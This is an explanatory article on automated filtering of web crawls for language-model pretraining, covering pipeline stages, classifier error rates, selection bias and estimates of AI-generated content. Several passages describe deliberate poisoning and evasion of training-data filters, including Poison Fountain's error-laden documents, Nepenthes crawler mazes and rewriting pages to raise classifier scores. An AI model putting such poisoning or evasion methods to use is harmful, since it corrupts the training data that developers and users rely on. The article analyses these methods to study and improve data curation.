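# The limits of automated filtering for web-scale pretraining data

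## How a web crawl becomes training data, and how filters err

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the public web. Nobody can read that much, so developers use software to choose which pages go into the training corpus. Some of these filters are hand-written rules, and the rest are classifiers, statistical models that have learned from examples to sort documents into categories. Every filter removes some pages its developers would have liked to keep and lets through some they would not. Most practical questions about web data concern how common these two kinds of error are and how much harm they do.

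The raw material usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free public archive, started in 2007, now holds more than 300 billion web pages. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, produces a new release roughly every month. The August 2026 release took two weeks to collect and contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The crawler had visited about two-thirds of the addresses before, with only 0.7 billion new to the archive.

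*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion captures (saved copies of pages) per crawl across the 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. Of those, 1.59 billion (58%) yielded at least 500 characters of main text. The rest were mostly log-in screens, menus and files with little or no text, which a text classifier can't usefully assess. Recent crawls are smaller than the average, and the 2026 releases that Common Crawl has announced range from 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages.

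### From crawl to corpus

Most pipelines share the same basic steps. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, examined seven widely used public datasets. All seven were built using text extraction, language and rule-based filtering, and deduplication, and four add a machine-learned quality filter at the end.

Extraction means getting text out of a saved page's HTML, which also contains markup, menus and scripts. The extraction tool can only estimate which part a person would have read. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) got better results by extracting the text again. The paper compared models of the same size trained on text from three extractors, scoring them on a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's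 version scored 20.7, against 24.1 and 24.5 for the two dedicated tools. The extracted text, before any quality filtering, is the pool. The *DataComp-LM* pool covers every crawl before 2023 and holds 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

The next step is language identification. A small classifier estimates the probability that each document is in a given language, and the curator keeps documents in the languages the model is meant for. This step alone can remove most of the pool. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) rebuilt the DataComp-LM (DCLM) filters and ran them on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool. The English filter by itself kept 28.2% of the tokens.

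Rules then drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short, too long or repetitive, and pages with too many symbols or too few letters. One of the DCLM rules requires at least two occurrences of common English words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with". In the rebuild, the repetition rule on its own left 45.3% of tokens and the common-word rule 50.4%. The whole rule-based stage, including the English filter, left 13%. Much of the 87% removed was therefore text in other languages rather than bad text.

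Deduplication removes copies. The web is full of mirrors, aggregators and templated pages, and the crawler can add more copies when several links lead to the same page. The AI company Hugging Face explains this in its account of building FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, formally described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, gives unusually full counts for this stage. The institute first compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from a document's text, and found that 67% of the documents were exact copies of others. It then used MinHash, which finds documents that share nearly all their wording, to remove 23% of what was left. Finally, it cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents.

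| Stage of Olmo 3's web pipeline | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After language and rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

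The quality classifier scores each remaining document by how much it resembles a chosen set of good examples, or by a rating learned from a language model. The curator then sets a threshold and removes documents that score below it. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents. The Olmo 3 team sorted documents into 24 topics and 20 quality bands and drew more heavily on the better bands. In the DCLM rebuild, deduplication and the quality classifier together reduced the surviving share from 13% of tokens to 2.1%. The original DCLM run kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or about 1.6%. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference, since a small random sample contains fewer copies of the same page than the full pool does.

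Some developers add filters for particular kinds of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek removes batches of auto-generated and templated pages to lower the risk of model collapse (the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models). The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a separate classifier for sensitive content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flags suspicious documents with little computation, and a trained classifier then checks only those. On the data for the last phase of training, the keyword list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, but the two steps together removed 4.96%, because the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

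Pipelines with the same stages produce different corpora. Mansour and Heckel trained a model to identify which of three datasets a passage came from. All three were built from Common Crawl with similar rules and deduplication, yet the model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Small differences in processing create detectable differences in format, vocabulary and subject matter, and a curator who adopts someone else's filter also inherits the particular kinds of errors it makes.

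### The vocabulary of error

Flagging a document means marking it for removal. Whether the flag is right depends on what the curator wanted, and the software's only information about that comes from its rules or training examples. A false negative, or miss, is an unwanted document that the filter keeps, and a false positive, or wrongful removal, is a wanted document that it removes.

*Nepenthes* is a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, which it generates by chaining together words that often follow one another. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces what happened to one such maze. Two of the 2025 crawls had captured 36 of its pages, and the paper reports finding one of them in the FineWeb documents from those crawls. The page includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English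 with a confidence of 0.985, since the filter doesn't test whether English text makes sense.

Filters are likely to remove useful technical pages by mistake, because source code and formulas contain many symbols and few ordinary words, which the usual rules treat as signs of junk. Mansour and Heckel note that some pipelines drop any text containing a curly bracket because it suggests code. Developers who want code in their training data have to work around such rules. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection used subject-specific curation methods for its Beam model to preserve valuable science, mathematics and code.

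Counts like these are easier to compare as rates. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of wanted documents that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Each rate is calculated from only wanted or only unwanted documents, so it does not depend on prevalence, the true share of unwanted documents in the pool.

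A curator also needs to know what the filter removed and what it kept for training. Precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Purity is the share of kept documents that are wanted. Coverage is the share of wanted documents that are kept, which for a single filter equals its specificity.

Suppose the filter is a detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a text. People in the field distinguish generated text, which a language model wrote outright, from edited text, which a person wrote and a model revised, but this example calls both generated. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages with enough text contained one or the other in August 2026. The example therefore uses a prevalence of 25%, along with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The last two are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic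 simple, and real detectors can do better or worse.

A million pages then contain 250,000 generated pages and 750,000 human ones. The detector removes 225,000 of the generated pages and misses 25,000. It also wrongly removes 7,500 human pages and keeps the other 742,500. The remaining corpus has 767,500 pages, of which 25,000, or about 3.3%, are generated, so purity is 96.7%. Coverage is 99%. Precision is 96.8%, because 225,000 of the 232,500 removed pages were generated.

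Precision and purity nearly coincide here, but only by accident. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

purity = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *s*)]

As prevalence rises, precision goes up and purity goes down. The same detector, with the same 90% and 1%, gives quite different results on different pools:

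| Prevalence of generated pages | Precision | Generated share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 96.8% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 9.2% |

A developer can learn very little about the remaining corpus from a detector's precision alone, even if it is 99%. More than a third of the pages removed from the first pool were written by humans, yet the remaining corpus is almost clean. In the last pool, almost every removal was correct, but nearly one in eleven of the kept pages is generated.

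If the detector flags pages at a lower score, sensitivity rises, but so does the false-positive rate. Losses also build up along a pipeline. If five filters in a row each wrongly remove 5% of the wanted pages that reach them, and their errors are independent, 77% of the wanted pages remain.

These rates hold only for documents similar to those used to measure them. Drift is a change in a classifier's error rates that occurs because its input documents have changed, without anyone trying to fool it. For example, a new language model that writes in a different style can cause drift. Evasion occurs when someone deliberately produces or alters text so that a classifier misjudges it.

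An average crawl has 1.59 billion readable pages, so a 1% error rate affects about 16 million of them. One person checking a page a minute would need around 130 working years to review those pages. At the rates assumed in the example, the detector would leave about 40 million generated pages in the corpus and wrongly remove 12 million human-written ones for each crawl, and Olmo 3 started from 104 crawls. A curator can inspect a sample of the errors and estimate the rest, but cannot find and correct them one by one.

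### What a miss costs

Curators mostly want to keep out junk, machine-generated text, and harmful or planted text. An error rate that is tolerable for one of these may be too high for another.

Each page of junk (spam, boilerplate or broken text) that a filter misses wastes a little computing time, and the damage grows roughly in proportion to the amount missed. That damage may be smaller than people have assumed, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models with enough training did better on an unfiltered pool than on any filtered version they tried. A filter that misses one page of junk in ten can therefore still be useful.

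A single missed page of generated text may do no harm either, and it may be accurate and well written. But as generated text makes up a larger share of the training data, new models learn more of their style and information from older ones, including their errors. The figure that matters to the curator is in the last column of the table above, and it gets worse as generated pages become more common on the web, even if the detector itself gets no worse.

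For harmful text, the share that a filter misses is much less informative, because a handful of documents may hold the knowledge a developer wants the model to lack. Planted text is worse in one respect, because its author wrote it for models to learn from and may have tested it against known filters first. Developers have reason to accept many wrongful removals to avoid such misses. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, and their pretraining filter, which relied on keywords alone, discarded 8.42% of all documents to remove a much smaller amount of text about dangerous biology.

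## Training and checking a quality classifier

Developers train quality classifiers in two main ways. They can collect a small set of text they consider good and train a classifier to distinguish it from unfiltered web text, or they can have a large language model rate a sample of pages and train a much smaller model to predict the ratings. What a classifier's score measures depends on the curator's examples or on the instructions to the large model, because neither method starts from a definition of quality that software could test directly.

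### Learning from a good set

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, describes the good-set method. The curator chooses a good set, such as encyclopedia articles, books or answers to questions, and draws equal numbers of documents from it and from the pool. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers (384 in this study), so that similar texts get similar lists. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then finds the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two groups. The resulting classifier gives any new document a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the document came from the good set.

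The pool documents used to train the classifier are drawn at random, so some may be as good as anything in the good set. The classifier therefore learns how the good set differs from ordinary web text, which is not quite the same as how good text differs from bad. To keep the top *k*% of the pool, the curator scores a sample, finds the score that *k*% of the sample exceeds, and removes every document that scores lower.

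Early filters of this kind mostly used Wikipedia and books as the good set. The DCLM filter uses text closer to a chatbot's answers. According to Mansour and Heckel, its good set combines instruction-style data from OpenHermes 2.5 with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier is fastText, which uses the words and short phrases in a document and is fast enough to run on billions of pages.

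A quality classifier's results depend on which set of good examples it is trained on. Nait Saada and colleagues compared several sets and found that none gave the best models on every benchmark, although the DCLM combination did reasonably well on all of them.

### Copying a large model's ratings

The best-known product of the rating method is FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) summarizes how Hugging Face made it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. Running that model on the whole pool would have taken far too much compute, so Hugging Face trained a 110-million-parameter classifier to predict the score from the text. Keeping the pages that score at least 3, the usual threshold, leaves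 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

How faithfully does the small model copy the large one? Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, the report on a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria, give unusually full figures. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. Their instructions asked about accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and did not mention teaching. A small classifier then learned the labels, with these results on 10,000 documents:

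| Llama's label | Classifier: low | Classifier: medium | Classifier: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 922 | 463 | 77 |
| Medium | 203 | 5,219 | 623 |
| High | 32 | 531 | 1,930 |

The two models agreed on 81% of documents, and only about 1% were labeled high by one and low by the other. But if a curator keeps the 2,630 documents that the classifier labels high, only 1,930 of them are ones that Llama also labeled high, a purity of 73%. Coverage is 77%, since the classifier puts 563 of Llama's 2,493 high documents in a lower class. Most of these mistakes, in both directions, are between high and medium, so they may do little harm. The classifier also read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so problems after that point could not affect the score.

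If an accurate classifier is too slow to run on a whole crawl, a faster one can be trained to reproduce its decisions. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, the developers first trained fastText on about 6,000 documents that a large model had scored from 0 to 5. It reproduced the exact score only about 54% of the time. BERT, a larger classifier that takes word order and context into account, reproduced 70.7% of scores exactly and 93.9% to within one point. But it processed only 96.5 documents a second, and at that speed the 1.59 billion readable pages in an average crawl would take about 190 days. The developers therefore trained a new fastText classifier on about 480,000 of BERT's decisions to keep or discard a document. It processed 8,880 documents a second, which would cut the time to about two days, and agreed with BERT on 94.4% of decisions in a fresh batch.

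The 94.4% figure measures only agreement with BERT, which had learned imperfectly from the large model. The agreement is also on a yes-or-no decision, which is easier to copy than a six-point score. The final classifier inherits errors from both earlier models and can add its own.

Developers can extend both methods to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) did this for the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and compared language models trained on the text each selected. The choice of classifier made only a modest difference.

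### What the good-set score ranks by

It is natural to assume that the good-set method finds the pages most like the good set. The mathematics gives a different answer. Let p_good(x) be the probability of finding document *x* in the good set, and p_pool(x) the probability of finding it in the pool. The training data contains equal numbers from each, so by Bayes' rule the best possible classifier would give *x* the score

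s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_pool(x)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p_pool(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / [1 + r(x)], where r(x) = p_good(x) / p_pool(x)

The score rises with the density ratio *r*, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. Unequal numbers of training examples would change the scores but not the order. A document can have a high ratio because it is common in the good set or because it is rare in the pool.

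A page whose type makes up 8% of both the good set and the pool has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.5. A page whose type makes up 2% of the good set and 0.5% of the pool has a ratio of 4 and a score of 0.8. The second page ranks higher, although its type is only a quarter as common in the good set.

The curator keeps pool documents whose ratio r(x) is above some cutoff. Since p_pool(x) equals p_good(x)/r(x), the kept text has the distribution of the good set with every document below the cutoff removed and the rest weighted by 1/r(x). Good-set documents that resemble ordinary web pages fall below the cutoff, so they have no counterpart in the corpus, even if they are typical of the good set.

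Real classifiers only approximate the ideal one, so Nait Saada and colleagues tested the prediction with language models of 350 million parameters. They trained the models on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, varying the good set and the value of *k*. Each selection was large enough to train a model without repeating any text. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, and its loss on the good set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

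Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except when the good set was mathematics pages, where the strictest selection was probably too specialized. Loss on the good set usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the good sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. If the method worked by finding text like the good set, the loss should have kept falling, but it did so only when the good set was the ARC-Easy questions themselves.

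To see why, they sorted one good set, KnowledgePile, into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top band but rose sharply on the bottom band. The top band was also closer to the ARC-Easy questions in subject and style, which would explain how benchmark scores could improve while loss on the whole good set got worse.

Another method selects pool documents so that their overall mix resembles the good set. With OpenOrca, a collection of questions and model-written answers, as the good set, this method produced lower loss on the good set than the classifier did, but also lower ARC-Easy accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers used the top 20% of the pool as a new, much larger good set, trained a second classifier on it and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly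 on the new good set. Filtering may therefore still help a curator who has plenty of good text.

These results don't show that the score measures quality in general. The researchers proposed a test that counts text A as cleaner than text B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. When they made text worse by shuffling its tokens, the test mostly ranked the versions in the expected order, but it didn't do so for the classifier's score bands. Models trained on some middle-scoring pages predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did, possibly because the middle-scoring pages were more varied.

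The classifier trained on OpenOrca gave shorter documents higher scores because OpenOrca documents are shorter than typical pages in the pool. A first adjustment to the lengths in the training data did not remove this bias, but a further adjustment did. The KnowledgePile classifier had no such bias, so the problem comes from the particular examples rather than the method. A curator can easily check for length bias by comparing document lengths in the good set, the pool and the selection.

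These experiments used small models and relied mostly on one easy benchmark, so they are better evidence about what the classifier selects than about how much a large model would gain from it.

### Checking the scores

The easiest check is to read some of the pages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) examined the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples. It also compared the rankings with an existing classifier's and examined the samples whose positions had changed most. Reading samples this way can reveal that a classifier rewards the wrong symbols or a particular format, but it is less useful for judging pages near the threshold, where small changes in score determine which pages enter the corpus.

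Curators can use human labels to estimate a classifier's error rates. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an account of building an Arabic model, tested three fastText classifiers on equal numbers of texts that people had labeled high or low quality. An even split gives reliable estimates for both classes, but it is a poor guide to how much of the text kept from the full pool will be good. If a classifier keeps 80% of good pages and 20% of bad ones, 80% of what it keeps from an evenly split test set is good. In a pool where only one page in ten is good, the figure is 31%.

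Another approach is to change one feature of a page and see whether the score changes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and told a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. In the table, a reversed rejection is a page that scored 2 or less before the rewrite and reached the threshold of 3 after it.

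| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column follows the body of the paper, but the abstract attributes the 7% to FineWeb-Edu. The paper's table gives only mean scores, so it does not resolve the conflict. A range of 5% to 7% across the three classifiers is safe to cite.

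FineWeb-Edu had the smallest rise in mean score, but it still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages at a threshold of 4, where the researchers consider it the weakest of the three. Rewriting raised average scores in all 26 subject areas examined. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a badly organized page clear. But a page with nothing to teach should not be rated educational just because it has an encyclopedia's tone, which anyone with access to a language model can add deliberately.

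Part of the classifier's error comes from the large model's ratings. The researchers gave each of 100 pages to three master's students, with the same scoring instructions the large model had received. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a large gap on a scale where one point can decide whether a page stays. But the researchers had deliberately picked pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so 0.77 is not an estimate of how much Llama overrates a typical page. Training the classifier to match Llama's ratings more closely would not fix this error, because the classifier would reproduce the overrating.

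### When the benchmark resembles the good set

Developers judge a quality classifier mainly by training a model on the text it selects and running benchmarks on that model. The results are hard to interpret if the classifier gives high scores to text that looks like the benchmarks. To test for this, Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 FineWeb documents, then ranked all 100,000 texts with four classifiers. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

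The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the items high. The Gaperon classifier, which had broader instructions, did not noticeably raise their rank. The training examples probably explain the difference. The DCLM good set is full of short questions with direct answers and brief explanations, and FineWeb-Edu's instructions specified material that would be useful in a school.

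This matters because benchmark questions leak onto the web. If a curator keeps the 5% of documents with the highest DCLM scores, leaked questions in the pool become about 20 times as common in the resulting corpus. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data, which included DCLM text, and for 1% in its predecessor's. These estimates are rough because some matches were generic questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The two corpora also differ in more than their filters.

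The result rests on only thirty-five items, and the team had built one of the four classifiers itself. Still, it is consistent with what the Apple and Oxford researchers found using a different approach, that the selected text is more like the benchmarks even when it is less like much of the good set. A gain on benchmarks may therefore come from better text, from more text in exam format, or from benchmark questions that appear in the selected text.

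The Gaperon models give some idea of what happens when a classifier is trained to select for something else. The versions trained mainly on the filtered text tended to beat comparable models in French and English when a language model judged their writing, but they scored lower on benchmarks. The researchers could not rule out other causes for the lower scores, such as shortcuts in the training code. In an earlier trial with models of 1.5 billion parameters, the top 10% of text by their own classifier had done about as well as FineWeb-Edu. The evidence for a tradeoff between benchmark scores and better prose is therefore suggestive at most. A curator can at least include some tests that look nothing like the good set.

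### Whose writing and which subjects are lost

Average scores can also hide losses that fall on particular groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured whose mentions are lost when developers filter a corpus for harmful or low-quality text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 crawl and identified named people whose gender and origin they could look up. They applied two lists of offensive words, three toxicity classifiers and two good-set quality classifiers. The table shows the share of mentions that four of these seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the study's term and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

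| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as good set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as good set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

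All five filters for harmful text removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women, usually Western women. Pornography partly explains this. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered samples. The quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often. They also removed far more text overall, so a curator worried about representation should look at them first.

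Two quality classifiers were poor substitutes for toxicity filters because they kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The classifier based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones.

The study counts the people mentioned in documents, which is weak evidence about who wrote them. It also covers only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database in which men and Westerners are overrepresented. Older work addresses authorship more directly. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues scored US high school newspapers with a copy of GPT-3's quality filter and found that articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. Dodge and colleagues examined C4, an early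 public web corpus, in 2021, and Stranisci and Hardmeier summarize the finding as a link between filtering and a drop in terms for groups that face discrimination. They also cite 2024 work by Lucy and colleagues on language filters, which can exclude people who write in nonstandard varieties of English before the quality classifier scores their text.

The density ratio explains why good-set classifiers would have this effect without any rule against a group or dialect. If a way of writing is common on the web and rare in the good set, its ratio is low. This lowers the score of a well-informed page in that style relative to a dull page in the style of the good set.

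Scores also differ by subject, for similar reasons. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, science scored among the highest, and a threshold of 3 or 4 would leave some subjects heavily overrepresented. An educational filter should do this, but it is a problem for a developer who wants a model to know about subjects that score low.

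Rules can do even more damage to a specialized subject. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 2,000 documents from real software documentation through a rebuilt FineWeb pipeline, and 0.3% survived, compared with 55.3% in the C4 pipeline. The main cause of the FineWeb losses was a rule that requires most words to contain a letter.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each subject. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built *GneissWeb*, an IBM corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, and found that pages on science, education, technology and medicine are harder to read than average. A single readability threshold would have removed good pages in those fields, so the researchers took the subject into account. The same approach could work for classifier scores, but it depends on a second classifier to identify the subject, which will also make mistakes.

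### Do quality classifiers favor machine-written text?

There is good reason to suspect that they do. Half of the DCLM recipe's good set is OpenHermes, a collection of instructions that language models wrote. Emami Gohari and colleagues relied on language models even more. Of the 200,000 good examples for one of their classifiers, 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and articles that a language model generated. The other 10,000 were web pages that a language model had rated highly.

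By the density-ratio argument, any feature more common in such a good set than in the pool should raise a page's score. The stylistic patterns of language-model prose are an obvious candidate, but there are few direct tests of whether classifiers learn to reward them.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested quality classifiers on text collected from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent documents with deliberate errors. The DCLM classifier scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it a mean score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for FineWeb's own documents. People who checked a sample of the Poison Fountain text found errors in 69.6% of it, so a high score did not depend on the text being correct.

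Machine authorship may not explain the result either. Most Poison Fountain text is written as technical documentation, which both classifiers might score highly regardless of who wrote it. The DCLM classifier also rejected much of the output from Nepenthes, the maze of nonsense pages, so it does not score all generated text highly.

The Wikipedia experiment has a similar problem. A language model wrote all the rewritten pages, and their scores rose in every subject. The increase could come from the encyclopedia format, the model's style or better organization. Having people write some of the pages, or asking the model for a different style, would have helped separate these explanations.

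Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, got a less worrying result with YouTube comments. They compared human comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that 35 language models generated for the same videos, joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, and ran them through a typical filtering pipeline. Human comments and the most varied of the generated sets survived filtering at the highest rates. Scores for educational value were similar across all sets. On a separate quality classifier, human comments were more spread out than comments generated without guidance on what to discuss, which clustered in the middle class. This test holds the subject constant, but comments are short and informal, so the results may be a poor guide to articles or product pages.

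The evidence is therefore thin, and it points to format at least as much as to authorship. A better test would use ordinary web pages and compare human and generated versions with the same subject, length and layout. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of pages contain generated or edited text. If a quality classifier kept those pages at twice the rate of the others, they would make up 39% of the filtered corpus.

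## Estimating how much of a crawl is AI-generated

How clean a filtered corpus is depends on prevalence, the share of crawled pages that are AI-generated. Nobody can observe prevalence directly. A researcher can run a detector on a sample of pages, but it will flag some human-written pages and miss some generated ones, so the share it flags is not the same as the share generated.

The detector in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If 25% of pages in a crawl are generated, it flags 23.25% of all pages, which is slightly too low. If 2% are generated, it flags 2.78%, which is much too high. At these error rates, the flagged share overstates prevalence when less than about 9% of pages are generated and understates it when more are.

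Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backward. Write *q* for the flagged share and keep *p*, *s* and *f* for prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Flags come from generated pages caught and human pages misjudged:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With 23.25% of the crawl flagged, it gives (0.2325 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.25, the true AI-generated share.

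In practice the error rates are uncertain. The table shows how the estimate changes with the rates a researcher assumes.

| Assumed error rates | 2% flagged | 10% flagged | 25% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.5%, *s* = 90% | 1.7% | 10.6% | 27.4% |
| *f* = 1%, *s* = 90% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 27.0% |
| *f* = 1.5%, *s* = 90% | 0.6% | 9.6% | 26.6% |
| *f* = 1%, *s* = 70% | 1.4% | 13.0% | 34.8% |

When the detector flags 2% of pages, raising the assumed false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5% cuts the estimate by two-thirds, but the same change barely affects the estimate when the detector flags 25%. An error in the assumed sensitivity changes every estimate by the same proportion, so the error in percentage points is largest when prevalence is high. The formula can also give a negative estimate, as it does when 2% of pages are flagged and the assumed false-positive rate is 2.5%. The assumed rate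 must then be wrong for those pages, because the detector flagged fewer of them than false positives alone should produce.

University websites are a real example of the low-prevalence problem. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English pages from Common Crawl. It flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT's release, and 1.0% of those from 2026. Perhaps half of the 2026 flags are therefore errors. The detector also flagged 0.76% of the 669 .gov pages from 2026, or about five pages, which is too few to establish any trend.

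### Old crawls as a control

The formula should use the detector's false-positive rate on ordinary web pages. Benchmarks of tidy human prose are a poor guide to this rate because web pages also contain templates, lists and product descriptions. A better test is to run the detector on Common Crawl pages from before 2022. Hardly anyone published generated text then, so any page it flags is almost certainly an error.

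Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021. Their main detector was the open Pangram model, which is related to a commercial product. They set its threshold to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. On the old crawls, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A researcher who corrected the 28.5% using the benchmark's 1% false positive rate and a sensitivity of 90% would estimate that 31% of those bilingual pages were already AI-generated before 2022.

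To check whether the flagged pages might be early AI-generated text, the researchers also ran the company's newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. The false flags also clustered within sites, which suggests that site templates caused many of them.

Researchers can also use a control to set the detection threshold. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, adjusted two detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. The researchers treat their results as lower bounds, but the detectors should also have wrongly flagged about 1% of the human-written articles. Subtracting these false positives leaves roughly 4% if the detectors caught every AI-generated article, and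 more if they missed some.

Researchers can't use old crawls to measure how much generated text a detector misses, because those crawls contain almost none. They must instead estimate sensitivity from labeled examples, which they usually produce with a handful of models and prompts. They also have to assume that the false-positive rate measured on old crawls roughly holds for newer pages.

### An estimate for all pages

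The most thorough estimate so far, from Visokay and colleagues, puts the AI-generated share at about 24% for August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. Within each crawl, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many other sites link to a domain and how well connected those sites are. They took every domain in the top tier and a sample from each of the others, to get enough pages from the few very well-connected sites. They then reweighted the results to match the actual mix of pages in each crawl.

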